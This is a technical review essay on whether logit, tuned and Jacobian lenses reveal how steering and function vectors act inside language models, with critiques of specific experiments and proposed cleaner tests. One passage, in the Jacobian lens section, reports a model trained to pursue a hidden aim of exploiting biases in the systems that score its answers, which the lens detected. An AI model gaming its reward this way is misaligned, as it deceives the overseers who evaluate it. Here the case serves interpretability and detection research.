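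Whether a steering vector translates into recognisable words also depends on what it is for. A vector for a topic or emotion makes many of the same words more likely whatever the prompt, so a list of related words can describe it fairly well. A function vector's projection can show at most the type of answer. A vector for a behaviour such as backtracking may not favour any particular words until later layers respond to it.

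The comparison between CCS and simpler methods suggests that cleaner extraction helps, but it covers only two concepts. In most other comparisons, the studies differ in layer, purpose and method at once, so the evidence doesn't show which matters most.

An unreadable projection is a warning sign for an answer vector, because such a vector is supposed to promote one known word. Billa's vector for "odd", for example, did not point towards that word and barely steered the model. An unreadable projection is little evidence against a vector for a function or a behaviour, which may act through later layers or through many small changes in the logits that don't show up in the top 50. Nadaf therefore recommends judging a vector by how well it steers on test prompts, because someone who looked only at the projection would discard vectors that work more than 90% of the time.

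## What does the lens show when it reads the steered run?

The logit lens often shows the effect of a function vector when it reads the steered run. On the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the antonym vector raised the share of right answers that ranked in the lens's top ten tokens from zero to 100%, at the template and layer where the change was largest. For capitals on base Llama, the same measurement showed almost no effect, although steering produced the right capital 88% of the time.

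Nadaf concludes that function vectors work differently in different model families. The evidence for this is weak, and the result for capitals is hard to reconcile with what a lens must show at the last layer.

### How to measure the change

Nadaf applied the lens to runs with and without the function vector and compared the two. Let $S_\ell$ be the share of questions for which the first token of the right answer ranks in the top ten at layer $\ell$. The change that the vector causes is then

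$$\Delta_\ell = S_\ell(\text{with } v) - S_\ell(\text{without } v)$$

Suppose we add a capitals vector at layer 4, and the lens at layer 20 shows the right capital for 2 of 90 countries without the vector and 47 with it. The vector then raises the share of correct readings by 45 out of 90, or 0.50.

For each task, Nadaf reports the largest change over all templates and layers. This maximum shows whether the lens detected the vector's effect at any layer, but not at which one. An answer that became readable at layer 10 and one that became readable only at layer 32 could both give a change of 1.00. In a 32-layer model, the second would be no use as an early warning, because the lens output at the last layer is the model's own prediction.

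### Large changes on Mistral, small ones on Llama

On base Llama, the best steered reading for capitals was 0.078, up from 0.056 without the vector. For first letters it was 0.035, up from zero. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, most of the changes were very large.

| Task (Mistral instruct) | Best unsteered reading | Largest change | Steering, best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.326 | +1.000 | 0.96 |
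| First letter | 0.174 | +1.000 | 1.00 |
| Past tenses | 1.000 | +1.000 | 1.00 |
| Spanish translations | 0.989 | +0.989 | 0.90 |
| Plurals | 0.711 | +0.989 | 1.00 |
| Hypernyms | 0.140 | +0.965 | 0.84 |
| Object colours | 0.071 | +0.918 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms | 0.091 | +0.614 | 0.44 |
| Upper case | 0.333 | +0.250 | 0.26 |
| Capitals | 0.056 | +0.078 | 0.54 |

The capitals task is the clear exception. The vector steered more than half of the answers correctly on its best template, but there was almost no sign of this in the lens readout. Nadaf takes this to mean that tasks can work differently even within one model, and describes the family difference as a general pattern with exceptions.

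Some of the large changes mean less than they seem to. For past tenses, the lens already found every answer without the vector, yet the largest change is also 1.00, so the two numbers must come from different templates or layers. The vector may have made the answers readable earlier in the network, or improved results on a template that the model normally handles badly. Both would be real effects of steering, but the largest change alone doesn't distinguish them.

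The result for colours has another weakness. With one template, the lens score rose from 0.012 to 0.918, or from 1 object in 85 to 78. But, as with the unsteered readings, a model that merely favoured colour words could have most of the possible answers in its top ten. Counting how often the right colour ranked first would show whether the lens had identified that colour or only that the answer was a colour.

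Antonyms are better evidence because the right answer depends on the word in the prompt, and no single top-ten list could cover every answer. The steered reading must therefore contain information about that particular word.

### Effective vectors usually change the reading

On each of the six models, tasks where steering worked better also tended to show larger changes in the lens output. The correlations range from 0.52 on the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the result isn't statistically significant, to 0.88 on the instruction-tuned Mistral. On the two Llama models they are 0.84 and 0.82.

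A correlation doesn't show how large the changes were, so the changes on Llama could all be smaller than those on Mistral. But if Llama's vectors generally didn't change the lens's reading, it would be surprising for changes in the reading to correlate so closely with steering success. Nadaf's statement that Llama's and Gemma's vectors barely alter the reading covers only tasks where the lens had already failed without steering, not tasks such as plurals, where both methods worked.

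Some correlation is also inevitable, because a vector that makes the right answer the model's next token more often must make that answer appear more often in the last-layer reading. The correlation therefore shows that effective steering often shows up in the lens reading, but not that it does so before the output.

### The missing capitals at the last layer

At the last layer, the lens should have shown most of the capitals that base Llama produced when steered. With Nadaf's best vector, the model answered 44 of 50 test questions correctly.

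The reported maximum of 0.078 corresponds to 7 of 90 countries. Assuming that both measurements used the same vector, layer and strength, at least 37 of the 44 correct answers must have begun with some other token, even if all seven countries were among the 50 test questions.

There are several ways this could have happened:

- **The capital came later in the output.** The steering score allows for this. But the vector comes from worked examples in which the capital directly follows the prompt, as in "country_capital: France → Paris". A vector that reproduces their effect should usually make the capital the very next token.
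- **The readings left out the last layer.** Nadaf writes that the maximum covers "all subsequent layers", which should include layer 32, and the unsteered readings do extend that far.
- **The two tests used different settings.** In the worked example for this task, the vector goes in at layer 4 for both measurements, but the strength used for the lens reading isn't stated. A weaker vector might have changed few answers.
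- **The readout was faulty.** The code might, for instance, have recorded the residual stream before adding the vector. A fault of this kind should have affected every task, though, and the same measurement found large changes on Mistral.

In the instruction-tuned Llama, which uses the same tokens, the lens found the right capital for a third of the countries without any steering. The search may still have used the wrong version of each capital's token here, but that is not an obvious explanation.

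The paper's results don't show which explanation is right. The quickest check would be to print the first token the steered model generates for each country, with its rank in the last-layer reading. If the model starts with "Paris" but the lens doesn't rank "Paris" first, the measurement is wrong.

The same discrepancy appears on instruction-tuned Mistral. The unsteered reading for capitals never exceeds 0.056 and the vector adds at most 0.078, so the steered reading can be at most 0.134, or 12 of 90 countries. Yet the steered model answered 27 of 50 questions correctly. Capitals give a low reading on both base Llama and Mistral, so the cause may have more to do with this task, or how the lens was scored on it, than with the model family.

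### Do function vectors work differently in different families?

Nadaf proposes that function vectors work in two ways. In Mistral, they write information about the answer into directions that the unembedding can read. In Llama and Gemma, they redirect attention or change which MLP units respond, which affects the output without leaving a trace the lens can detect.

The contrast must be less sharp than that, because a function vector is the same for every question, so later layers have to work out the right antonym for each word on Mistral too. Mistral's vectors project to more correct answers than those of the other families, but still to very few. At most, the families might differ in how soon the later layers' work becomes readable.

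Nadaf supports the proposal with "three independent signals", which are the changes in the lens, activation patching and the lengths of the vectors.

#### Changes in the lens

The individual results mostly compare base Llama with the instruction-tuned Mistral, so a difference could come from the model family or the type of training. The clearest difference on a single task is for first letters, with a reading of at most 0.035 on Llama and a change of 1.000 on Mistral. But on this task the lens reading may be for the wrong token, "A" without a leading space.

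That problem may not affect all the models equally. Mistral's tokenizer normally adds a space before a word it encodes on its own, but the Llama 3.1 and Gemma tokenizers do not. So on Mistral the same code could have looked for " A", the token that the model is likely to produce, and on the others for "A".

The unsteered scores fit this explanation. With the right token, the lens should score at least as high as the model's accuracy, as long as the model answers straight away.

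| Model | First letter, accuracy | First letter, lens | Spanish, accuracy | Spanish, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.56 | 0.420 |
| Llama instruct | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.64 | 0.477 |
| Gemma base | 0.45 | 0.105 | 0.61 | 0.432 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.62 | 0.307 |
| Mistral base | 0.23 | 0.233 | 0.59 | 1.000 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.11 | 0.174 | 0.60 | 0.989 |

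On both tasks, the lens scored below the model's accuracy for all four Llama and Gemma models and above it for both Mistral models. The families differed in these scores before steering, and a scoring difference would carry over to the steered readings.

Vocabulary size could add to the effect. Mistral has about 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma. A smaller vocabulary tends to split words into shorter pieces, and the first piece of a Spanish word is easier to get right than the whole word.

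Scoring is unlikely to explain everything. The lens scored above the model's accuracy on all six models for past tenses, and on all but the instruction-tuned Mistral for plurals. But until someone repeats the steered readings with verified tokens, we can't tell how much of the difference between families is real.

#### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which layers carry a piece of information. Nadaf used two runs of the same task, one steered with the function vector from the matching prompt template and the other with a vector from a different template. He copied the residual stream between the runs one layer at a time and measured how often the patched run gave the right answer, using up to five pairs of templates per task and 50 questions per pair.

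In an earlier version of the paper, Nadaf reports average recovery of 0.275 to 0.295 on the Llama models and 0.101 on the instruction-tuned Gemma. He infers that Llama's vectors act at a few specific layers, while Gemma's spread their effect over many. But this difference separates Llama from Gemma, which are supposed to share a mechanism, and doesn't distinguish Mistral from both.

The later version gives the best recovery at any layer for each task. Averaged over the tasks tested, this best recovery is 0.59 and 0.64 for the two Llama models, 0.49 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.49 and 0.59 for Mistral. The model families overlap almost completely. Individual results also changed a great deal between versions. For colours on the instruction-tuned Mistral, recovery went from zero at every layer to 0.93.

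Some of the zeros are puzzling for the same reason as the missing capitals. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer should fully determine the next token, so the patched run should begin its answer just as the other run did. For capitals on the instruction-tuned Gemma, steering produced the right answer 98% of the time on average, and vectors generally worked almost as well across templates, yet Nadaf reports zero recovery at every layer. Either the capital usually wasn't the first token, or the patching test was scored differently or contained an error.

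Patching results, even if reliable, could show that the information passes through layer 15, but not whether an attention head or an MLP put it there, or whether the unembedding could decode it.

#### The lengths of the vectors

Gemma's function vectors have an average length of about 280, compared with 16 to 21 on Llama and 10 to 13 on Mistral. Nadaf suggests that this may simply reflect the scale of Gemma's residual stream. The argument for two mechanisms depends on whether longer vectors work better when they steer prompts with a different template.

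The length of a steering vector correlates with accuracy only on the instruction-tuned Mistral, and the correlation there is 0.13, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. On base Mistral the correlation is −0.01, about the same as on Llama and Gemma, so it doesn't distinguish Mistral from the other families either. Nadaf also multiplied the vectors by a range of strengths when steering. If the tests on other templates kept the best strength, a vector's original length would matter little.

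#### The missing test

None of the three signals measures attention or MLP activity directly. Nadaf names patching individual attention heads as the next step but did not do it. Another test would be to freeze the attention weights, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal. If Llama's function vectors work by redirecting attention, freezing the weights should remove most of their effect on Llama and much less of it on Mistral.

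A claim about model families would also need evidence from more families. Three families with two models each can easily differ by chance or because of an unrelated feature, such as the tokenizer. *Steering off Course* found that steering works much better on some models than on others, so a new comparison should also match models by steering success before comparing their lens readings.

### Steering a speech model to listen

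Nadaf's score tests only for the right answer. A vector can change an intermediate reading in other ways, some of which are easy to miss when checking only the model's next word.

In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied a logit lens to PersonaPlex, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, while a user was asking about renewable energy. The intermediate layers tended to predict the user's next words. After the user said "pros", the lens decoded "and", and after "and" the decoded tokens included "cons".

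To follow this over time, Chang and colleagues used the lens to compute two scores at each layer: the probability of the user's next audio token, and the average probability of the model's own text and audio tokens. While the user spoke, the first score was high in intermediate layers but stayed low in the final layers, because the model still had to produce its own output at every step, and that output was usually silence.

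When the user interrupted the model mid-speech, the listening score took 7 to 8 time steps, about 0.6 seconds, to recover. Without an interruption, it rose almost at once. During the delay, the model tended to miss the user's first words, including the crucial first word of test questions such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?"

Chang and colleagues then built a steering vector from the difference between activations in the speaking and listening states, and added it at the start of the interruption. On PersonaPlex, correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, and responses that mentioned the first word or a synonym rose from 40% to 72%. They report that the vector speeds up the switch from speaking to listening, which they also track with the lens scores.

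For a vector like this, the steered reading to check is the user's next word in the intermediate layers. The last layer would mostly show silence even if the vector had worked perfectly. This is consistent with the rule that the last-layer lens matches the model's output, because the vector changes what the model takes in before it changes what the model says.

The same could be true of function vectors on Llama. A capitals vector might fill the top ten at layer 15 with words such as "city" and "capital" before any particular city appears. A score that counts only "Paris" would stay the same, even though a person reading the list would notice the change.

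### A cleaner test

A clean test would use the same token, the same position and the same score throughout. For the capitals task, it could work like this:

1. Choose the layer and strength for the vector on one set of countries, and keep the other countries for the test.
2. Run each test prompt without the vector, with the vector, and with a set of random vectors of the same length added at the same place.
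3. Record the first token that the steered model generates. For the main comparison, keep the prompts where this token begins the right answer, and report how many prompts drop out.
4. At the last position of the prompt, record that token's rank and probability after every layer in every run.
5. Check that the last-layer readings match the model's own logits before interpreting any of the others.

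Taking the token from the model's actual output avoids having to guess whether it starts with a space. If the model always picks its most likely token, that token must also rank first at the last layer of the steered run. The remaining question is how many layers earlier it begins to rise.

The random vectors show how much the reading changes when any vector of that size disturbs the model. Their length has to match the function vector's within each model, because a length of 20 would be large for Mistral and tiny for Gemma. A second control is needed because any function vector also carries traces of the model having processed worked examples. Adding a plurals vector to the same capitals questions would show which changes are specific to capitals.

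It would also help to measure how much the whole ranking changes between the steered and unsteered runs, not just the rank of the right answer. This would catch a vector that first raises the rank of words about cities. Vectors that act over several tokens also need readings during generation. For example, the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained acted mostly on the first token of the answer, so a reading a few tokens later could have missed it.

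The main result would be the first layer at which "Paris" ranks clearly higher in the steered run than in the unsteered run and the controls. If that were layer 12 of 32, the lens would show the effect of steering well before the output, but if it were layer 31, the lens would be accurate and give almost no warning. If the model families really differ, "Paris" should rise early on Mistral and late on Llama and Gemma, for the same tasks and with equally successful vectors.

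## Does correcting the lens layer by layer recover what it misses?

Correcting the lens for each layer makes some answers readable a few layers earlier, but it hasn't yet shown what function vectors do. Nadaf's test used a correction too limited to rule out a mismatch between layers, and applied it only to runs without a function vector. The Jacobian lens, which estimates how later layers will use a vector, can reveal words that the plain lens misses, but its main tests on steered runs use vectors for concepts, not function vectors.

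### Why earlier layers might use different coordinates

The plain logit lens decodes a layer's vector as if the later layers added zero to it. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. Suppose the later layers add 5 to one coordinate of the vector on every prompt. The unembedding is suited to vectors that include this 5, so it may decode an earlier vector incorrectly because the 5 is missing.

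"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measures the distortion by comparing the logit lens's average predictions over a large amount of text with the model's own. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differ by about 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the last token the model has read.

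The way hidden-state dimensions vary also changes from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions begin to vary far more than the others at layer 4. Even without those two, how the dimensions vary together drifts steadily with depth, and in many models it changes sharply at the last layer. We would expect this if layers stored the same information in different directions, but new information added at each layer could also cause some of the drift.

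### How the tuned lens learns its correction

The tuned lens gives each layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, and applies them before the model's normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The offset replaces the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix can rotate, stretch and mix the numbers. Training looks for the values that minimise

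$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own next-token distribution, and the loss is zero when the lens reproduces it exactly. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the right answer. If the model is about to continue "The capital of France is" with "a beautiful city", training pushes the lens towards "a". Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a lens trained on right answers might learn to solve the task itself.

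Each matrix starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the plain one. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million in total. The resulting lenses predicted the models' outputs much better than the plain lens, with far less distortion. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily need a new lens.

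### A correction that cannot rotate

Nadaf used a simpler correction to check whether different coordinates explained the lens's failures:

$$T_\ell(h_\ell) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h_\ell + b_\ell$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in $h_\ell$ is multiplied by its own scaling factor. The map is called diagonal because the matrix for this scaling has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. It can scale or shift each number separately, but it can't mix them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 8,000 trained values per layer, whereas a full matrix would have 16.8 million.

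The training loss is also different, because it measures the squared distance $\lVert T_\ell(h_\ell) - h_L \rVert^2$ between the corrected vector and the final residual stream. It therefore rewards similar vectors rather than similar predictions. Nadaf trained on about 8,176 examples. The twelve tasks have 1,022 questions in total and eight templates each, which gives the same number of prompts, so the training set was probably the bare test prompts. A full matrix could easily overfit so few examples, so the simpler map is a reasonable choice.

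In 14 cases, steering succeeded but the lens reading failed, and the correction made the lens reading pass in only one of them. That case was the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Llama, where the lens score rose from 0.047 (4 of 86 words) to 0.128 (11 words), and 9 words were enough to pass. In the other 13 cases, the score changed by an average of −0.005, which is not statistically significant. The score for capitals on base Llama stayed at 0.056.

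The main comparison has only 10 such gaps, and Nadaf doesn't explain in the main text why the counts differ. Scoring the sentiment task by first tokens might account for the four extra cases, and Nadaf names this task as one of them on the instruction-tuned Gemma. But another of the four is on the instruction-tuned Mistral, where steering failed on the sentiment task, so that case needs a different explanation.

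A diagonal map cannot undo a rotation, so the 13 remaining gaps do not rule out a coordinate mismatch, although Nadaf concludes that they do. For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" and "Lyon". The logit of "Paris" is the first number, and the logit of "Lyon" is its negative. An intermediate layer holds the last layer's vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

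| Right answer | Last layer | Intermediate layer | Best diagonal correction | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Lyon | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |

At the intermediate layer, the second number holds the answer, but the unembedding reads only the first. The first number is 0 on both prompts. No scaling factor can change that, and an offset would move both prompts by the same amount. A full matrix solves the problem by moving the second number into first place:

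$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training the diagonal map to minimize squared distance makes the problem worse. The squared error is lowest when the map sets the second number to zero. This reduces the error from 8 to 4 on each prompt but erases the only number that contained the answer.

Nadaf found a similar pattern across 100 combinations of layer and model, where larger corrections tended to go with greater losses in readability (correlation −0.478). Nadaf suggests that minimizing squared error favors reproducing the directions that vary most, which mainly carry grammar and position, and that this slightly disturbs the weaker signal for the answer. If so, the correction was poorly suited to finding hidden answers even where no rotation was involved.

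A small reduction in error is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that there is little to correct or that a diagonal map can't correct it. The corrections reduced the squared error by 24.9% on average for Mistral, 10.8% for Llama and 2.8% for Gemma. Nadaf takes the small figure for Gemma to mean that its intermediate layers already use nearly the same coordinates as the last one. But suppose later layers add the second number to the first, turning $(u_1, u_2)$ into $(u_1 + u_2, u_2)$, and the two numbers average zero and vary independently. The best diagonal map then reduces the error by 0%, although the plain lens misses everything that $u_2$ contributes to the answer.

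### What would a perfect correction have shown?

A full matrix might not have recovered what the lens misses either, because both kinds of correction are meant to reproduce the model's final state. A perfect correction would turn every intermediate vector into the last layer's vector, so the lens would show what the model was about to output.

For capitals on base Llama, the unsteered model rarely ranked the right city in its top ten, so a perfectly corrected lens, one that accurately predicted the unsteered output, would score 0.056, the same as both of Nadaf's lenses. In most of the other cases, such a lens would not close the gap either.

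The 13 remaining gaps are therefore weak evidence that steering works in a way no linear lens can detect. Testing that would require applying a corrected lens to the steered runs, where the model does go on to output "Paris". Nadaf reads steered runs with only the plain logit lens.

### A lens trained on 100 million tokens

Billa trained tuned lenses for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B on 100 million tokens of web text. The Pythia lens gave nearly the same accuracy profiles as a publicly available tuned lens, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The tuned lenses made the correct answers readable two to five layers earlier than the plain lens did, though a small nonlinear network could find some of them even earlier.

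The largest improvement Billa reported in a middle-to-late layer was for geography on Gemma. At layer 22 of 26, the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first rose from 0.260 to 0.698. Nadaf, using diagonal maps, had found almost nothing to correct in Gemma. The two studies used different questions and different sizes of Gemma, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But Billa's result makes it harder to argue that Gemma's intermediate layers already use the final coordinates.

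The model itself answered only 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly. If this figure and the tuned lens's accuracy cover the same prompts, then on at least 9.7% of them the lens gave the right answer and the model's final output was something else. The model may have favoured "Asia" at layer 22 and then switched to "the", or the lens may have learned to favour place names in such sentences. We can't tell which from accuracy alone.

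Being able to read the answer at earlier layers didn't help with choosing where to steer. The table shows the layer where each lens was most accurate, and how much of the best possible steering effect Billa got by adding an answer vector at that layer.

| Prompts | Best layer | Plain lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
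| Sequences | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The plain lens led to the better choice of layer in four of five families. It failed on geography only because it pointed to the last layer, where Billa's readings may be faulty. The tuned lens also pointed to the last layer for arithmetic, so excluding that layer could improve its result too.

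Billa's explanation is that the model applies its own normalisation and unembedding to a steering vector, not a learned correction. A vector that becomes readable only after correction may therefore have little direct effect on the answer. Like the rest of Billa's argument, this explanation covers only the direct effect. The evidence is also thin, because Billa steered towards only one target word per family and computed the vectors from averages over just three prompts for analogies, four for word changes and ten for sequences.

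### A trained lens can run ahead of the model

A tuned lens learns which final predictions tend to follow which activations. It can therefore learn to predict "Paris" from a vector that encodes "France" and "capital", even if the model hasn't yet retrieved "Paris" at that layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this problem on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. On such prompts, the tuned lens tended to skip to the output instead of showing the intermediate step. The researchers found it less useful than the plain logit lens for following the model's internal work.

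Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output, replaced the activations along each one with their average value, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

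Even directions that the tuned lens hardly used had some effect on the model's output, so a steering vector along one of them could influence the model while barely changing the lens's reading. Attention may explain part of this difference, because the researchers changed every position at once, while the lens reads each position separately.

A lens that predicts "Paris" before the model has retrieved it may still be useful to someone who wants early warning of what a steered model will say. But its predictions would need to stay accurate after a vector has changed the activations.

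### Steered activations can lie outside the training data

Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses on ordinary text and kept their interventions close to ordinary activations. In one test on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten directions most important to the lens with values from another piece of text. They then compared how the lens's prediction and the model's output changed. The changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the plain one. Steering with a long vector can push activations much further from anything in ordinary text.

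The tuned lens may treat a steering vector much as the plain lens does. At the layer where the vector is added, steering changes the tuned lens's input to the unembedding, before normalisation, by $A_\ell \alpha v$. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and mainly adjusts how it maps directions that vary in the training text. If normal text hardly varies along $v$, training will tend to leave $A_\ell v$ close to $v$.

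Function vectors are a special case because they come from the difference between two kinds of normal run. At a strength of 1, the steered activations may resemble those of a prompt with worked examples, but at a strength of 5 they may not resemble those of any normal prompt. If Nadaf's correction was indeed trained only on bare prompts, it had a further disadvantage, because its training data would not include the change that worked examples make to the activations.

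Training the lens on steered runs as well would address this, but the lens would have to be shown to work on steering vectors left out of training, because it might only work on the ones it was trained on.

### Estimating what later layers will do

An early alternative to training a correction was to run the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before applying the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that this only partly worked on GPT-Neo. It also skips the layers in between.

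The Jacobian lens includes all of them, but replaces what they do on a particular prompt with an average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Position $t'$ can be $t$ or a later position, so the top tokens are words the current vector would tend to make the model say, now or later. The matrix comes from the effects of changes, not from matching the model's predictions, so it is less likely to capture mere associations.

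In the earlier model with three numbers, the plain lens missed the effect of the steering vector $(0, 0, 2)$ because the third number raised the score for "Paris" only at a later layer. That layer's derivative was 3 when the third number was above 0.5 and zero otherwise. If the third number is above 0.5 in half of ordinary contexts, the average derivative is 1.5. Multiplying the steered vector $(0, 1, 2)$ by $J_\ell$ then gives $(3, 1, 2)$, so "Paris" ranks first at the layer where the steering vector is added.

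But if the third number is almost never above 0.5 on ordinary text, the average is close to zero and the Jacobian lens misses the vector too. The lens can also show an effect that doesn't exist. With the average at 1.5, a vector of $(0, 0, -2)$ appears to push strongly against "Paris", although the later layer doesn't respond to it at all.

The Jacobian lens uses the same matrix for every prompt, so at the injection layer it might show "capital" or "city" for a capitals vector, but not which city the vector will produce. The specific city can appear only at a later layer, after the model has combined the vector with the country in the prompt.

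It may also help little in the layers where function vectors work best. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Nadaf adds the best capitals vector for base Llama at layer 4 of 32. If Llama behaves similarly, the lens would show nothing recognisable until about layer 11.

In higher layers, the Jacobian lens does find words that the plain logit lens misses. One test used a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the plain logit lens's readings at the same positions, or in the Jacobian lens's readings of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

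### Does the Jacobian lens work on steered runs?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes many steering experiments, but most use directions taken from the lens. In one set of two-step questions, the researchers swapped the lens's direction for the intermediate answer (such as "spider") with its direction for another word (such as "ant"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave the answer for the new word in 70% of trials. This confirms that the model uses these directions, but not that the lens would detect a vector made some other way.

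A more relevant experiment used concept vectors built without the lens. For each concept, the researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average residual stream for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a readable part, made from 16 of the lens's token directions, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

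They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to swap that item for another using each part separately. The readable part was only a small share of the vector, but when the two parts were scaled to equal size, it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The researchers ran a similar comparison on questions with an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they kept the readable directions for that concept fixed at their unsteered values throughout the run, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its influence must have come through changes to those directions in later layers. A Jacobian lens could therefore miss such a vector at the injection layer but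 might detect it a few layers later.

These results may not extend to function vectors. The concept vectors stand for things with names, and the tasks ask the model to name them or reason with them, so readable words are more likely to matter. Other processing seems to bypass the readable directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, the model named a French author when asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

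Recalling a country's capital may or may not depend on the readable directions. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, recalling simple facts doesn't involve them, but swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital. The researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on these directions.

The direct test would apply the plain lens, a fully trained tuned lens and the Jacobian lens to the same steered runs on base Llama, with the controls described earlier. If the corrected lenses show "Paris" at layer 15 and the plain lens shows it only at layer 31, the plain lens misses information that a fixed matrix can recover. If all three show it only at layer 31, either the model determines the city very late or the earlier layers hold it in a form that no fixed matrix can translate.

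## Can a nonlinear probe find what the lenses miss, and how do we know it is not guessing?

A nonlinear probe can find some answers that the logit lens misses, but we need a control task to tell whether it read them from the model or guessed. Nadaf trained such probes for the ten cases where steering worked and the lens reading failed, and they succeeded in five. In one of the other five, even a perfect probe would have failed the test, and in another it would have passed only narrowly, so Nadaf's description of these five as invisible to every decoder he tried is too strong.

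Nadaf also trained and tested the probes only on runs without a function vector, so the probes can show what the model represented before steering but not what steering changed.

### How a probe can learn the task by itself

Suppose a vector in an early layer encodes "France" and the fact that the prompt asks for a capital. A probe trained on prompts about France can learn to output "Paris" from this vector, even if the model hasn't retrieved "Paris" yet. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the vectors preserve the input.

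Their remedy is to train the same probe on a control task with random answers. In part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets one of 45 tags such as noun or verb, the control task gives every word a random tag and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs in every sentence. No language model could have learned these pairings, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

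$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at the random task, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off units to discourage memorising, didn't reliably help.

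Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

### What a low score can and cannot show

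Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that there is no difference between learning a task from the vectors and showing that the vectors encode it, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. They measure the information that a vector $R$ carries about an answer $T$ as

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

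Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the vector, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error, measured in the same units. With eight equally likely colours, $H(T)$ is 3 bits. If a probe still has an average error of 2 bits, the vector carries at least 1 bit about the colour, but it could carry all 3. A probe's score is therefore a lower bound on the information in the vector, and a weak probe can miss some of that information.

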